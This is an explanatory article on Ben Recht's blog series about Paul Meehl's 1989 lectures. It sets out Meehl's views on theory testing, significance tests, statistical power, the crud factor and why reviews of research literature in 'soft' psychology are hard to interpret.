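# Ben Recht's blog series on Paul Meehl's philosophy of science

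## Meehl's 1989 lectures and Recht's 2024 series

From about late April to late July 2024, Ben Recht wrote a series of blog posts on "Philosophical Psychology", a graduate course that the psychologist Paul Meehl taught at the University of Minnesota in 1989. Despite its title, the course is mostly about the philosophy of science: how researchers test theories, when they should give one up, and why the statistical tests psychologists rely on reveal so little about whether their theories are true. Recht teaches electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, and works on machine learning, the field that builds prediction programs by fitting them to data. His posts follow the lectures loosely. He simplifies Meehl's arguments, finds new examples for them, and comments on how they look now that computers do most of the calculating.

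### Paul Meehl

Meehl (1920–2003) spent his whole career at Minnesota. He earned his doctorate there in 1945, immediately joined the faculty, chaired the psychology department at 31 and became president of the American Psychological Association at 42. Scott Lilienfeld of Emory University called him the most influential clinical psychologist of the second half of the twentieth century, according to *Paul Meehl*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of a symposium in his honor ten years after his death.

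In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) writes that Freud's psychology drew Meehl to the field while he was still in high school, and that he then studied at Minnesota under strict behaviorists, who looked for the external causes of behavior, had no patience with Freud and insisted on statistics. Meehl kept both influences, practicing as a psychoanalyst while also working on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire for assessing personality and mental illness. He helped devise a scale for it that identifies people who answer defensively.

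Meehl was also a working philosopher. He founded the Minnesota Center for Philosophy of Science with Herbert Feigl and Wilfrid Sellars. Almost all of its early staff rejected the stricter forms of operationism, the doctrine that a scientific concept means only the procedure that measures it. They held that a concept such as anxiety gets its meaning from its place in a network of laws, which connect it to other concepts and to observable things. A psychologist who accepts this can have a theory about anxiety itself and use a questionnaire score only as a sign of it. But the theory is then separate from the score, and a good deal can go wrong in connecting them.

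The University of Minnesota's *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl* lists 186 numbered items, including papers on the genetics of schizophrenia, the insanity defense and voting, and two from 1978 on telepathy. Also in 1978, Meehl published "Theoretical risks and tabular asterisks", which attacked psychology's dependence on significance tests. The asterisks are the marks researchers put beside "significant" numbers in their tables. Denny Borsboom of the University of Amsterdam said at the symposium that this paper was part of the reason he became a methodologist.

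Meehl defended statistics in the book that made his name, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked whether an experienced clinician or a simple formula based on past cases predicts better, given the same information about a person. He found 20 studies that allowed a comparison. The formula did better in 11 and the clinician in one, and eight were ties. In his 1965 update, the formula did better in 33 studies and the clinician in one, with 17 ties. Howard Garb, a psychologist who screens recruits for the US Air Force, told the symposium that both results favoring the clinician later turned out to be flawed.

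The formulas were often crude. Recht describes the earliest of Meehl's cases, a 1928 study in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors, such as whether a man had ever held a job, and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. A meta-analysis that William Grove and colleagues published in 2000 covered 136 comparisons between mechanical rules and clinicians. The rules were clearly better in 46% of them, the two did about equally well in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in under 6%.

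Recht argues that the scoring method explains this record. Suppose 30 of every 100 men with the same data reoffend, and a scorer penalizes each forecast by the square of its error, counting a new crime as 1 and none as 0. Forecasting *p* for everyone in the group then gives an average penalty of 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*², which is smallest when *p* is 0.3, the group's own rate. A judgment about a particular man can improve on that forecast only if it uses new information, and Meehl's rules give both sides the same information. Meehl considered the objection that a clinician may know something the table leaves out. For example, a table may give a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies on a Friday, while the clinician knows that the professor has just broken a leg. Meehl answered that we should also keep score of the clinician's exceptions and see whether they prove right more often than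 the table does.

Meehl complained about significance tests as someone who had argued for decades that psychologists should trust statistics more. Psychologists can use statistics to predict an outcome from past rates or to decide whether a theory is true, and he thought his colleagues had gone wrong in the second use.

### The recorded course

Meehl retired in 1990, and the university recorded his twelve-lecture 1989 course as a tribute and to preserve his views in one place. *Lecture 1 (of 12)* (1989), given on 5 January, covers the aims of the course and "metatheory", the study of scientific theories as objects in their own right, followed by a history of logical positivism, operationism and behaviorism. *Lecture 4 (of 12)* (1989), given three weeks later, discusses "verisimilitude", the idea that a false theory can still be close to the truth, and the difference between the core of a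 theory and its periphery. Lectures 6 to 8 cover the "soft areas" of psychology. According to the podcast Nullius in Verba, Meehl goes through ten "obfuscating factors" in these lectures that make the research literature hard to interpret, and gives advice to researchers, reviewers, editors and teachers.

The tone is informal. In a passage that the Association for Psychological Science quotes, Meehl separates scientists from pseudo-scientists by whether they "play the game honestly", and adds that anyone who decides to cling to "this damn theory whatever happens" has stopped playing. This test is hard to apply because Meehl also thought scientists are sometimes right to stand by a theory after a failed prediction. Much of the course is about how to tell when they are right to do so and when they are just clinging to the theory.

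### How Recht came to blog someone else's class

In *For All The Cows* (2026), the last part of an essay on the discovery of vitamins, Recht recalls that his research from 2015 to 2018 convinced him that his own field, machine learning, "was lying to itself about its foundations". He turned to statistics for firmer foundations and found its theory of knowledge "even more confused". Then David Blei, another machine learning researcher, sent him "Statistical Models and Shoe Leather", an essay by the statistician David Freedman, who held that good science depends more on legwork than on elaborate models. Recht read everything by Freedman he could find. Freedman's writing on the history of vitamins gave him the subject for an essay of his own, and students in his Berkeley seminar on the philosophy and history of automated decision making discussed a draft of it in the spring of 2024.

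Meehl does not come up in that recollection, so the step from Freedman to Meehl is inferred from the order of events. The immediate cause was a pointer to the recordings from Moritz Hardt, also a machine learning researcher, whom Recht thanks in his introduction to the series. Michael McGovern had copied the recordings from the university's website to YouTube, and Recht listened to them while using a rowing machine. He found them "riveting and addictive", wanted to write down his thoughts, and decided that a public commitment would force him to do it. He called the series an experiment in blogging about someone else's class and expected it to last a few weeks, but it took about three months.

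The series suited Recht's blog. The blog's name, *arg min*, is the mathematical notation for the input at which a function takes its smallest value, and Recht subtitles it "a blog of minimum value". Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *arg min*, gives its stated subject as the history, foundations and validity of "optimally" automated decision making. By 22 May Recht had written 13 posts and covered five of the twelve lectures. Five days earlier, the Nullius in Verba podcast episode *Aestimatio et Emendatio Theoriarum* (2024) had discussed lectures 3 to 5. Recht returned to Meehl after the series ended, publishing an analysis of the 1954 book in September 2025. Some months before that, his *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (2025) had offered his own account of what statistical tests are for.

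### Two readers

The count of 13 posts comes from *TLDR of Argmin's Summary of Half of the Meehl Lectures* (2024), a fellow blogger's summary for busy people. The blogger summarized the posts as "it's all Bayes and incentives", where "Bayes" means Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a degree of belief given new evidence. The blogger's longer summary was that evidence can disprove a theory but never prove it, that how convincing an experiment is depends on what the reader already believed, and that readers rightly discount results from people with careers to advance. The blogger was cheerful about this, since time "will clean up any mess that we make anyway".

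Jeremy Kun, who blogs about mathematics and programming, wrote about the series after it had finished and drew a different lesson from it. Kun had never heard of Meehl and usually finds the philosophy of science idle navel-gazing. Reading the posts made Kun aware of having been "glued" to the hypothesis test as the central way of learning anything in science. Kun wondered what the answer could be if not a properly run randomized trial with a large sample, and was relieved to find Recht describing an older kind of experiment, F. Gowland Hopkins's work on the diets of rats, that had managed without one. Kun called statistical studies in the social sciences "often junk".

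Two technically minded readers are little evidence of the series' wider influence. They probably disagree because the first had read posts on lectures 1 to 5, where Meehl deals with theories and evidence in general. His case against "soft" psychology doesn't begin in earnest until lecture 6. "All Bayes and incentives" is a fair joke about the first half, but it leaves out the part that changed Kun's mind.

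### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

That part depends on a few statistical terms, which can be introduced with a coin example. Recht explained some of these terms to doctors during the same weeks, as a guest on a medical podcast, in *Math Professor Ben Recht and I Discuss P-values and Confidence Intervals* (2024).

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to test whether it is biased. The *null hypothesis* is the statement they try to reject, here that heads and tails are equally likely. In psychology, it is usually that some effect or correlation is exactly zero, for example that a therapy makes no difference or that two traits are uncorrelated.

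Now suppose the coin lands heads 61 times. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as this one if the null hypothesis is true. Since the coin might be biased either way, "at least as extreme" means 61 or more heads or 39 or fewer. The probability of that with a fair coin is about 3.5%, so the p-value is 0.035. In a *significance test*, researchers reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a threshold, by convention 0.05, and call the result "statistically significant". They would reject it with 61 heads but not with 60, which gives a p-value of 0.057, although the two results are almost the same evidence.

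The threshold limits one kind of error, which is accusing a fair coin. The other kind is letting a biased coin go, and for that one needs *statistical power*, the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when an effect of a given size exists. Power has no single value. It depends on how large the bias is and how many times one tosses:

| Tosses | Heads needed to reject (or as far below half) | Power if the coin lands heads 60% of the time | Power if it lands heads 51% of the time |
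|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 46% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 532 | over 99.9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 5,099 | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 100,000 | 50,311 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 100 tosses, then, the test fails to detect a coin with a 60% bias more than half the time. A researcher who fails to reject the null hypothesis has not shown that the coin is fair, and may have tossed it too few times.

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the coin is fair, so a p-value of 0.035 does not mean there is a 3.5% chance that the coin is fair, although many people read it that way. To calculate that chance with Bayes' rule, one also needs to know how common biased coins are. Suppose a jar holds 10,000 coins, of which 100 land heads 60% of the time and the rest are fair, and each coin is tossed 100 times. The test rejects about 46 of the 100 biased coins and about 3.5% of the 9,900 fair ones, or roughly 348. Only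 about 12% of the 394 rejected coins are therefore biased. If half the coins were biased, about 93% of those rejected by the same test at the same threshold would be biased.

The last row of the table matters most for Meehl. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is fair enough for nearly any purpose, but with 100,000 tosses the test will almost certainly reject the null hypothesis. The rejection is correct, because the coin is not *exactly* fair. In *ok i reread that classic paper by paul meehl and* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman says that in psychology, the more data researchers gather, the easier it becomes to reject the null and so to "confirm" whatever theory they favor.

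## How a theory is tested and when it deserves to be kept

Gelman's complaint depends on the difference between rejecting a null hypothesis and learning that a theory is true. Meehl spent the first half of his course on that difference, asking how a scientist gets from a theory to a prediction and what the scientist should conclude when the prediction fails, before he turned to the tests themselves. He published the argument a year after the lectures, in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990).

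### What goes into a prediction

A theory alone doesn't tell anyone what will happen in a particular laboratory. To get a prediction out of it, a scientist has to add other premises, and Meehl wrote the whole set as a formula:

(*T* · *A*ₜ · *A*ᵢ · *C*ₚ · *C*ₙ) → (*O*₁ ⊃ *O*₂)

The dots mean "and". *T* is the theory under test. *A*ₜ stands for theoretical auxiliaries, which are further claims about the subject matter, for example that people have preferences and try to act on them. *A*ᵢ stands for instrument auxiliaries, which are claims about the tools of control and measurement. *C*ₚ is the "all else equal" clause, which rules out any other systematic influence on the result, and *C*ₙ is the claim that the experimenters set up the conditions they report. If all of this holds, whenever *O*₁ is observed, *O*₂ will be too.

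*Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) describes a test that could go wrong in many ways. A psychologist is testing a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. The psychologist measures introversion with a questionnaire, creates stress by falsely telling students that they got an F on an exam, and then has them make up stories about pictures, which a scorer reads for signs of wanting company. The prediction depends on the stories measuring that desire and on the false grade making students anxious. Meehl considered both assumptions arguably as doubtful as the theory.

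The "all else equal" clause is doubtful too. An A student may be angry at whoever marked the exam, and the anger may change the stories. A student used to failing may hardly care. The conditions may not hold either, because an assistant keen on the theory may unintentionally deliver the bad news differently to different people. Meehl added that psychologists usually leave some steps of the derivation unstated because they seem obvious.

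Suppose the students don't find the predicted pattern. Logic allows them to conclude that at least one premise is false, but not which one. Either the theory is false, or an auxiliary is, or all else was not equal, or the experimenters did not create the conditions they described.

Suppose a prediction needs four auxiliary assumptions, each with an independent 90% chance of holding. The chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. So even if the theory is true, about a third of the time at least one assumption is false, and the prediction may fail for that reason. If each assumption has only a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold drops to 24%. That is probably closer to the situation in "soft" psychology, where Meehl thought each auxiliary was often nearly as problematic as the theory itself.

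### Popper's danger and Lakatos's protected core

Meehl started from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a single failure can refute a general theory but no number of successes can prove it. On this view, scientists should put their theories in "grave danger of refutation", as Meehl put it in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978). Popper called a theory that survives such tests "corroborated", but he declined to turn corroboration into a probability that the theory is true.

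The formula makes refutation less conclusive than this suggests, because a researcher can always blame one of the other premises. Popper's rule, applied strictly, would make scientists reject good theories whenever an instrument malfunctioned. But if they could blame the instrument every time, they would never have to reject a theory.

Meehl thought psychology had drifted into the second situation. When he was a student, around 1940, the journals were full of "level of aspiration", a concept that was supposed to explain everything from mental illness to politics. Psychologists got bored with it without ever refuting it, and by 1978 recent textbooks barely mentioned it. His later example was the "risky shift", the idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals. Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers on it from the 1960s and concluded that psychologists still didn't know how the risk-taking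 of real-life groups compares with that of individuals.

Meehl took his remedy from Imre Lakatos, who had revised Popper's philosophy. Lakatos divided a research program into a hard core and a "protective belt". In Meehl's version, the belt contains the less central parts of the theory, all the auxiliaries, the "all else equal" clause, the conditions, and even the reported observations. When a prediction fails, researchers may keep the core and change something in the belt, which Meehl called a Lakatosian defense.

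If the introversion experiment fails, the psychologist may say that the best students were angry instead of anxious. This repair is reasonable if it leads to a new prediction, say that the expected pattern will appear among students with middling grades, and if new data then confirm that prediction. The repair should also grow out of the theory's own ideas, and it must still fit the results that the theory had predicted correctly. Lakatos called a program "progressive" when its repairs meet these conditions and "degenerating" when they only explain failures away. Meehl called the acceptable kind of repair "honest ad hockery". According to the show notes of Nullius in Verba, a similar phrase, "Don't make a mockery of honest ad-hockery", probably came from the philosopher Clark Glymour.

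### Money in the bank

Even a permissible repair takes effort, and Meehl thought most theories did not deserve it. In his view, scientists should defend a theory after a failure only if it already has "money in the bank", meaning a record of successful risky predictions. A risky prediction is one that would probably fail if the theory were false.

Meehl held that a theory earns credit mainly by predicting facts that would be improbable without it, so that its success would otherwise be a "damn strange coincidence". He named this principle after the philosopher Wesley Salmon. In his example, a theory of the weather impresses nobody if it correctly predicts that some rain will fall next April. If it picks out the five days on which rain will fall, people become interested. If it also gives the number of millimeters for each day, they take it very seriously, even if it is off by a millimeter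 or two. Meehl counts such near misses as successes.

Meehl's case for letting past credit protect a theory from a present failure depends on verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth. A newspaper report of a car crash that gets one driver's middle name wrong is still a good report. Similarly, physicists' account of the sun surely contains errors, but it is much nearer the truth than the ancient idea of a glowing ball of iron. Lakens (2017), in *Verisimilitude, Belief, and Progress in Psychological Science*, connects this to the "no miracle" argument, which holds that repeated success with novel predictions would be miraculous if the theories behind it contained no truth. A theory with such a record probably has something right in its core, so a new failure is more likely to come from the belt.

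The rule leaves to judgment how much credit is enough and which premise to change first, and Meehl did not think anyone could supply exact instructions. In *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992), he described scientific method as a loose set of guidelines and rules of thumb with a few strict rules added. He also used the "good-enough principle", which Serlin and Lapsley had earlier proposed in *Rationality in Psychological Research* in reply to his attacks on psychology. Under this principle, a theory can be good enough to keep working with even though everyone knows it is wrong somewhere.

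The psychologist Steven Hayes objects that keeping a theory because of its past successes is no longer Popper's method, since the theory then survives because evidence has confirmed it. In *Falsification and the protective belt surrounding entity postulating theories* (2004), he argues that Meehl saw the trouble with falsification, in effect recommended verification instead, and wrongly kept calling it falsification.

 

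Hayes is right about the label, since Meehl's bank account records a theory's successes, while Popper wanted to judge theories by their failures. This difference matters less for the rule itself, because Meehl gave credit only for predictions that could easily have failed.

The choice between Popper and Lakatos also affects how alarming a failure looks. After a run of unexpected failures to repeat published findings, many psychologists concluded that their field was in a "replication crisis". Rubin (2025), in *The replication crisis is less of a “crisis” in Lakatos’ philosophy*, suggests that they may have seen a crisis partly because they followed Popper. Under Meehl's rule, however, a theory deserves a defense only if it has made risky predictions that succeeded.

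### Putting a number on risk

Meehl also proposed a way to score a prediction. Ladislas Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, sets out the index, which multiplies two quantities:

corroboration = closeness × intolerance

Closeness and intolerance both depend on the *Spielraum*, the range of values that seemed plausible before the test. Closeness is 1 minus the ratio of the prediction's error to this range. The error is the distance from the observed value to the nearest edge of the predicted interval. Intolerance is 1 minus the ratio of the predicted interval's width to the same range. A precise prediction that comes true scores close to 1 on both.

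A correlation can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. One theory might imply only that it is positive, while another implies that it lies between 0.1 and 0.3.

| Prediction | Observed value | Closeness | Intolerance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

When the observed value is 0.4, the narrow prediction scores much higher than the directional one, even though the narrow prediction is wrong and the directional one is correct. Meehl wanted this result because the directional theory excluded only half of the possible values, while the narrow one excluded nine-tenths of them and missed by a twentieth of the range.

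The last row is harder to accept, because the narrow prediction gets even the sign wrong and still beats a correct directional prediction. If the observed values were spread evenly from −1 to 1, a researcher who predicted a random interval of width 0.2 would score about 0.66 on average. So a raw score means little unless one compares it with the score expected from guessing. The score also depends on the range of plausible values. If only values from −0.5 to 0.5 were plausible, the near miss in the second row would get 0.72. Meehl regarded the index as rough and tentative, and suggested averaging it over a series of studies to summarize a theory's record. Nalborczyk finds it unclear whether Meehl meant it for everyday use or as an aid to thinking.

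### Is this just Bayes' rule?

*TLDR of Argmin's Summary of Half of the Meehl Lectures* boils Recht's first posts down to "all Bayes and incentives". Its reasoning would make the index unnecessary, because Bayes' rule already rewards risky predictions. The post imagines a result that agrees with a model to 37 decimal places and asks how likely that would be if the model were wrong, which is Salmon's strange coincidence in other words. Meehl came close to making the same point when he wrote, beside his formula in *Why Summaries*, that the probability of *O*₂ given *O*₁, "absent theory", should be small. That probability is one of the inputs to Bayes' rule.

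The reading works well on a simple case. Keep the four auxiliaries with a 90% chance each, and assume that the prediction always comes true if they and the theory all hold. Otherwise it comes true only by luck, 10% of the time if it is risky and 50% of the time if it is merely directional. Bayes' rule then gives these degrees of belief in the theory:

| Belief before the test | After a risky success | After a directional success | After a failure of either kind |
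|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 87% | 62% | 26% |
| 95% | 99% | 97% | 87% |

The middle row shows Salmon's principle, since a successful risky prediction raises belief much more than a successful directional one. The bottom row shows the Lakatosian defense. Someone who was 95% sure of a theory should still be 87% sure after a failure, and should therefore suspect an auxiliary. In the last column, a failure lowers belief by the same amount whether or not the prediction was risky, so in this model the only advantage of a risky prediction is that its success raises belief more.

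The first difficulty is that Bayes' rule doesn't determine which prior is right. A risky success that raises an undecided colleague's confidence in a theory to 87% raises a skeptic's only from 1% to 7%. More evidence can settle the disagreement if it comes from risky predictions. Three independent risky successes would bring the skeptic to 77%, but three successful predictions of direction only to 4%. Priors therefore matter most in fields whose theories predict only a direction, which are the fields Meehl was worried about.

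The list of rival theories causes more trouble. The 10% chance of a lucky success is an average over every other theory that might be true, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose one overlooked rival deserves 30% of the probability that the theory is false, and that it predicts the same result with certainty. The chance of success without the theory is then 37% instead of 10%, and the undecided colleague should have moved to 65%, not 87%. The colleague can't detect a missing rival by calculation. Meehl's method has the same problem, because a scientist who judges that something would be a strange coincidence "absent the theory" is also guessing at the alternatives.

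Verisimilitude also fits the Bayesian account badly. If nearly every theory in psychology is strictly false, the probability that a given one is true should start near zero and stay there. A Bayesian can instead ask whether the theory is close enough to the truth to be worth keeping, but that claim is too vague to determine how probable any particular observation is.

Meehl used Bayes' rule as a tool, for instance to find out why doctors and psychologists make poor diagnoses. In *Cliometric Metatheory* he called it a formalism and denied that it is a law of how the mind works. "All Bayes" is also the blogger's phrase, not Recht's. When Recht appeared on the podcast Increments (2025), its hosts said he might be even more suspicious of Bayesianism than they were.

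Meehl proposed to settle which guidelines deserve trust by drawing a random sample of episodes from the history of science and checking statistically which features of a theory went with lasting success. Philosophers of science argued from favorite cases. A follower of Popper would cite a theory that was quickly abandoned, and an opponent would cite Prout's hypothesis, a nineteenth-century idea about atomic weights that recovered after chemists seemed to have refuted it. Meehl expected such arguments to go on forever, as they had among clinicians. He had studied clinical judgment statistically in 1954, and he wanted to study scientists' judgment the same way.

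## Why significance tests are weak tests of theories

Under Meehl's rule, a theory earns credit only when its risky predictions succeed, and he thought significance tests in psychology seldom provide such successes. He had made this argument more than twenty years before the lectures, by comparing psychology with physics.

### The 1967 paradox

A theory in physics usually predicts a number. A physicist measures the quantity and asks whether the result differs from the prediction by more than the error of measurement. Better instruments and more data shrink that error, so a false theory is less likely to pass the test. A theory in psychology usually predicts only a direction, for example that one group will score higher than another. The psychologist tests the null hypothesis that the groups don't differ, and counts its rejection as a success for the theory. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing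 in Psychology and Physics*, called it a paradox that better instruments and more data make this test easier to pass, when they make the physicist's test harder.

Meehl used two imaginary urns, one full of psychological theories and the other full of experiments, to explain how easy a significance test can be to pass. Someone draws one of each at random and declares, for no reason, that the theory predicts a higher score in the first group. If no two groups are ever exactly equal, this prediction has the right sign half the time. As the statistical power of the experiments rises, the share of worthless theories that pass approaches one half.

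Suppose half the true correlations in some field are +0.1 and half are −0.1, and a worthless theory predicts the sign at random. A researcher runs a two-sided test at the 5% level and calls the theory confirmed if the correlation is significant and has the predicted sign. For comparison, suppose another false theory predicts an exact value, like a theory in physics. It predicts a correlation of 0.2 when the true value is 0.1, and the researcher rejects it only if the data differ significantly from 0.2.

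| Subjects | Worthless theory that guesses the sign is confirmed | False theory that predicts 0.2 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 50% | under 0.1% |

If the true correlations were exactly zero, the guess would be confirmed 2.5% of the time at any sample size, which is roughly the false positive rate researchers think they have.

Suppose a good theory correctly predicts a positive correlation, and the true value is +0.3. With 100 subjects, the theory passes the significance test 86% of the time, about ten times as often as the worthless theory. With 10,000 subjects, it almost always passes, but only twice as often as the worthless one. So passing the test in the larger study is weaker evidence for the theory than passing it in the smaller one.

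More data still help a psychologist who is prepared to count failures against a theory. The good theory fails about one time in seven with 100 subjects and almost never with 10,000, so a failure in the larger study would be strong evidence against it. Meehl complained that psychologists instead gave failures no more weight than successes, and explained many failures away by blaming an auxiliary assumption.

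Gelman had read the 1967 paper several times before rereading it in January 2026 for a course, and he admits in *ok i reread that classic paper by paul meehl and* that he had missed its main point, which Meehl had put in italics in the first paragraph. Gelman trained in physics and was used to testing a model he liked until it broke, so the physicist's use of a test seemed ordinary to him. He also knew that Meehl opposed significance tests, and skimmed the paper as one more attack on them. The difference between physics and psychology is also easy to miss because the mathematics is the same in both and only the role of the null hypothesis changes. In physics the null hypothesis comes from the theory under test, while in psychology it is a claim that nobody believed in the first place.

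Meehl had his own explanation of why psychologists overlook the weakness of significance tests as tests of theories. A psychologist who finds a p-value below 0.001 knows not to claim that the theory is 99.9% certain, but still transfers some of that confidence from the statistical hypothesis to the theory behind it. Statistics courses encourage this by using the word "hypothesis" for both.

Gelman doesn't conclude that psychologists should imitate physics, because he thinks the precise models social scientists already have are gross oversimplifications that nobody expects to fit. He would rather build the best model available, expect it to be wrong, and improve it as data come in. He also says that Meehl identified the problem without offering much of a solution. This is a fair criticism of the 1967 paper, which left constructive suggestions for another occasion. Meehl later attempted a solution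 with his corroboration index.

### The crud factor

All of this assumes that the null hypothesis is practically never true. Meehl thought so because almost any two variables in observational social data have a small but real correlation, which he came to call the crud factor. His example was a father's religion and the speed at which a child names colors. Religion correlates with social class, which correlates with vocabulary and eagerness to please a teacher, and both of these could affect the child's speed. The correlation would be exactly zero only if all such influences canceled out.

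Meehl also had data from a questionnaire about family, school, hobbies and plans that the University of Minnesota's Student Counseling Bureau gave to 57,000 high school seniors in 1966. He and his colleague David Lykken cross-tabulated 45 variables, which makes 990 pairs, and found a statistically significant association in 92% of them. The typical variable had significant associations with 41 of the other 44. (The 1967 paper, written while they were still analyzing the data, gives 91% and "over 55,000" students.) Among the Baptists, 83% enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of the Lutherans. Only children were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. Meehl found some of these patterns easy to explain and others baffling, but with so many students, very few could be flukes.

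The 92% figure shows that associations are nearly everywhere, but it doesn't show that they are large, because a correlation of about 0.01 is enough for significance in a sample of 57,000. Meehl expected this objection and answered that the clinical scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory typically correlate with one another at 0.35 to 0.40. But those scales all come from one questionnaire, and Meehl warned that measures which share a method tend to correlate for that reason alone, so their correlations are a poor guide to the correlation between two variables picked at random.

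The size of the average correlation matters a great deal in ordinary studies. Meehl leafed through several journals and found that a typical study compared two groups of about 37 people. If the average correlation in a field is 0.30, a one-sided test on groups of that size comes out significant about 64% of the time, so a theory that guesses the sign at random has about one chance in three of success. Meehl thought even this was too low, because psychologists don't guess. They know from common sense that good traits tend to go together, so they can predict the sign correctly even with a worthless theory. If the average correlation is only 0.10, the same calculation for a random guess gives about 9%, not far above the nominal 5%. Meehl conceded that nobody, himself included, had accurate figures for the average in any field.

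Thirty years later there was still no agreed figure for the crud factor. In *Crud (Re)Defined*, Orben and Lakens (2020) reviewed how psychologists had used the idea and found that they often invoked it to dismiss effects that were significant but tiny. The paper attributes this to a "deep-seated lack of understanding" and calls for more work before the crud factor can become a useful concept. *The regression trap*, a paper on choosing targets for behavior-change programs, quotes Orben and Lakens's definition, in which causal structures link all the variables in a dataset and produce "real non-zero correlations".

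Other papers use the term in ways that have drifted from Meehl's meaning. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* examined 198 correlations between laboratory tasks, found a median of 0.13, and compared this with the crud factor, which it describes as the idea that correlations up to 0.20 are "nothing but noise". *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* says that some specialists in psychological measurement regard correlations in a range such as 0.10 to 0.30 as inconsequential. Both descriptions miss Meehl's point. Unlike noise, crud does not average out as the sample grows. A correlation of 0.13 may be real and still give a theory no support, if most pairs of variables in the field correlate about as strongly.

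To use the idea properly, a researcher would have to know how strongly seemingly unrelated variables in the field usually correlate, and whether the predicted correlation is stronger. That baseline is hard to estimate from published results. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* found that even the non-significant correlations in its sample were larger on average than they would be if the true values were zero. This could be crud, or it could be that many of the studies were looking for real effects and had too few subjects to detect them.

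Lykken and Meehl disagreed about how widely the argument applies. In a randomized experiment, subjects are assigned to the treatment by chance, so social class and upbringing can't create a correlation between the treatment and the outcome. By 1990 Meehl applied his argument only to correlational research and to experiments whose conclusions depend on a trait the subjects already have, such as introversion. Lykken and several graduate students thought this was too cautious. Meehl called their case strong but said it had not persuaded him.

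Meehl had been closer to their view in 1967, when he argued that almost any treatment affects arousal, attention or the wish to please the experimenter. He confidently predicted that, given a large enough sample, hungry people would differ from well-fed people in how fast they name colors. He expected such effects to be smaller than the correlations in surveys. His later, narrower position seems safer, because randomization removes the main source of crud he had documented. The side effects of the treatment remain, but a good control condition can reduce them.

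### Ten reasons to distrust a literature review

The crud factor is one of ten "obfuscating factors" that Meehl thought distort the published record in "soft" psychology. The first four are weaknesses in the chain of premises between a theory and its prediction.

| Factor | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loose derivation | The prediction depends on steps that nobody has stated | Good theories look bad |
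| Doubtful auxiliary assumptions | A test or a manipulation doesn't do what the researcher assumes | Good theories look bad |
| Doubtful "all else equal" clause | Some other influence works against the predicted effect | Good theories look bad |
| Experimenter error | Assistants carry out the procedure unevenly | Good theories look bad |
| Low statistical power | The study is too small to detect a real effect | Good theories look bad |
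| Crud factor | Variables correlate for reasons unrelated to the theory | Bad theories look good |
| Pilot studies | Researchers drop a line of work after a disappointing trial run | Bad theories look good |
| Selective submission | Researchers leave null results in a drawer | Bad theories look good |
| Selective editing | Journals prefer significant results | Bad theories look good |
| Detached claims of validity | Researchers call a weak measure "valid" and then forget how weak it is | Either |

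Meehl was especially impatient about low power, because researchers can usually fix it by recruiting more people. He compared running a study with 60% power to testing for acids with papers drawn from a jar in which 40% give the wrong answer. A chemist who tested 100 acids this way would report 60 acids and 40 failures.

Pilot studies, which Meehl had run himself, can hide evidence against a theory. A proper pilot is a small version of the main study, so when researchers abandon a topic because the pilot showed nothing, that result is lost. Pilots also help researchers exploit the crud factor. In the example with correlations of +0.1 and −0.1, a worthless theory passes half the time with 10,000 subjects. If researchers ran accurate pilots first and went ahead only when the sign was right, it would pass nearly every time.

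When Meehl's department moved to a new building, he went through his old files and found quite a few studies of adequate size that he had never submitted, simply because they showed no trend. He asked colleagues and students whether they submitted null results as readily as significant ones, and none claimed to.

The last factor is measurement. Suppose scores on an introversion test correlate with introversion itself at 0.40, a level psychologists often consider respectable. Introversion then accounts for 16% of the variation in the scores. Much of the rest may reflect something else that is just as stable from one testing to the next. The test may therefore correlate with another variable for reasons unrelated to introversion. This other influence can also hide a real effect by pulling the scores in the opposite direction.

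Meehl calculated the combined result for a hypothetical true theory that implies a correlation of 0.50. He assumed an 85% chance that each of two auxiliary assumptions holds, an 80% chance that the "all else equal" clause holds, and a 90% chance that the experimenters ran the study properly. He also assumed that the test has 96% power, and that every successful study and about a quarter of the unsuccessful ones get published. Under these assumptions, 84% of the published studies favor the true theory. For a worthless theory in a field where pilot studies have raised the effective crud factor to 0.40, the figure is 74%.

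The five probabilities for the true theory multiply to 50%, not the 59% he used, apparently because he counted only one of the auxiliaries. Correcting this lowers the true theory's score to 79% and cuts the gap from about ten points to about five. But Meehl also assumed that a study of a true theory always fails when one of its other premises is false. The crud factor should make some of those studies succeed, just as it does for studies of worthless theories. If it does so at the same 43% rate, the true theory's score rises to about 90%.

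So neither the ten-point gap nor any replacement for it is reliable, which was more or less Meehl's conclusion. The factors are large, have opposing effects, and vary between fields by amounts that nobody has measured. A worthless theory in a popular field with quick questionnaires can have a better record than a true one in a field where every subject takes a day to test. A reviewer who reads that 80% of studies support a theory can't tell from that figure whether the theory is true or worthless.

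### Hopkins's rats

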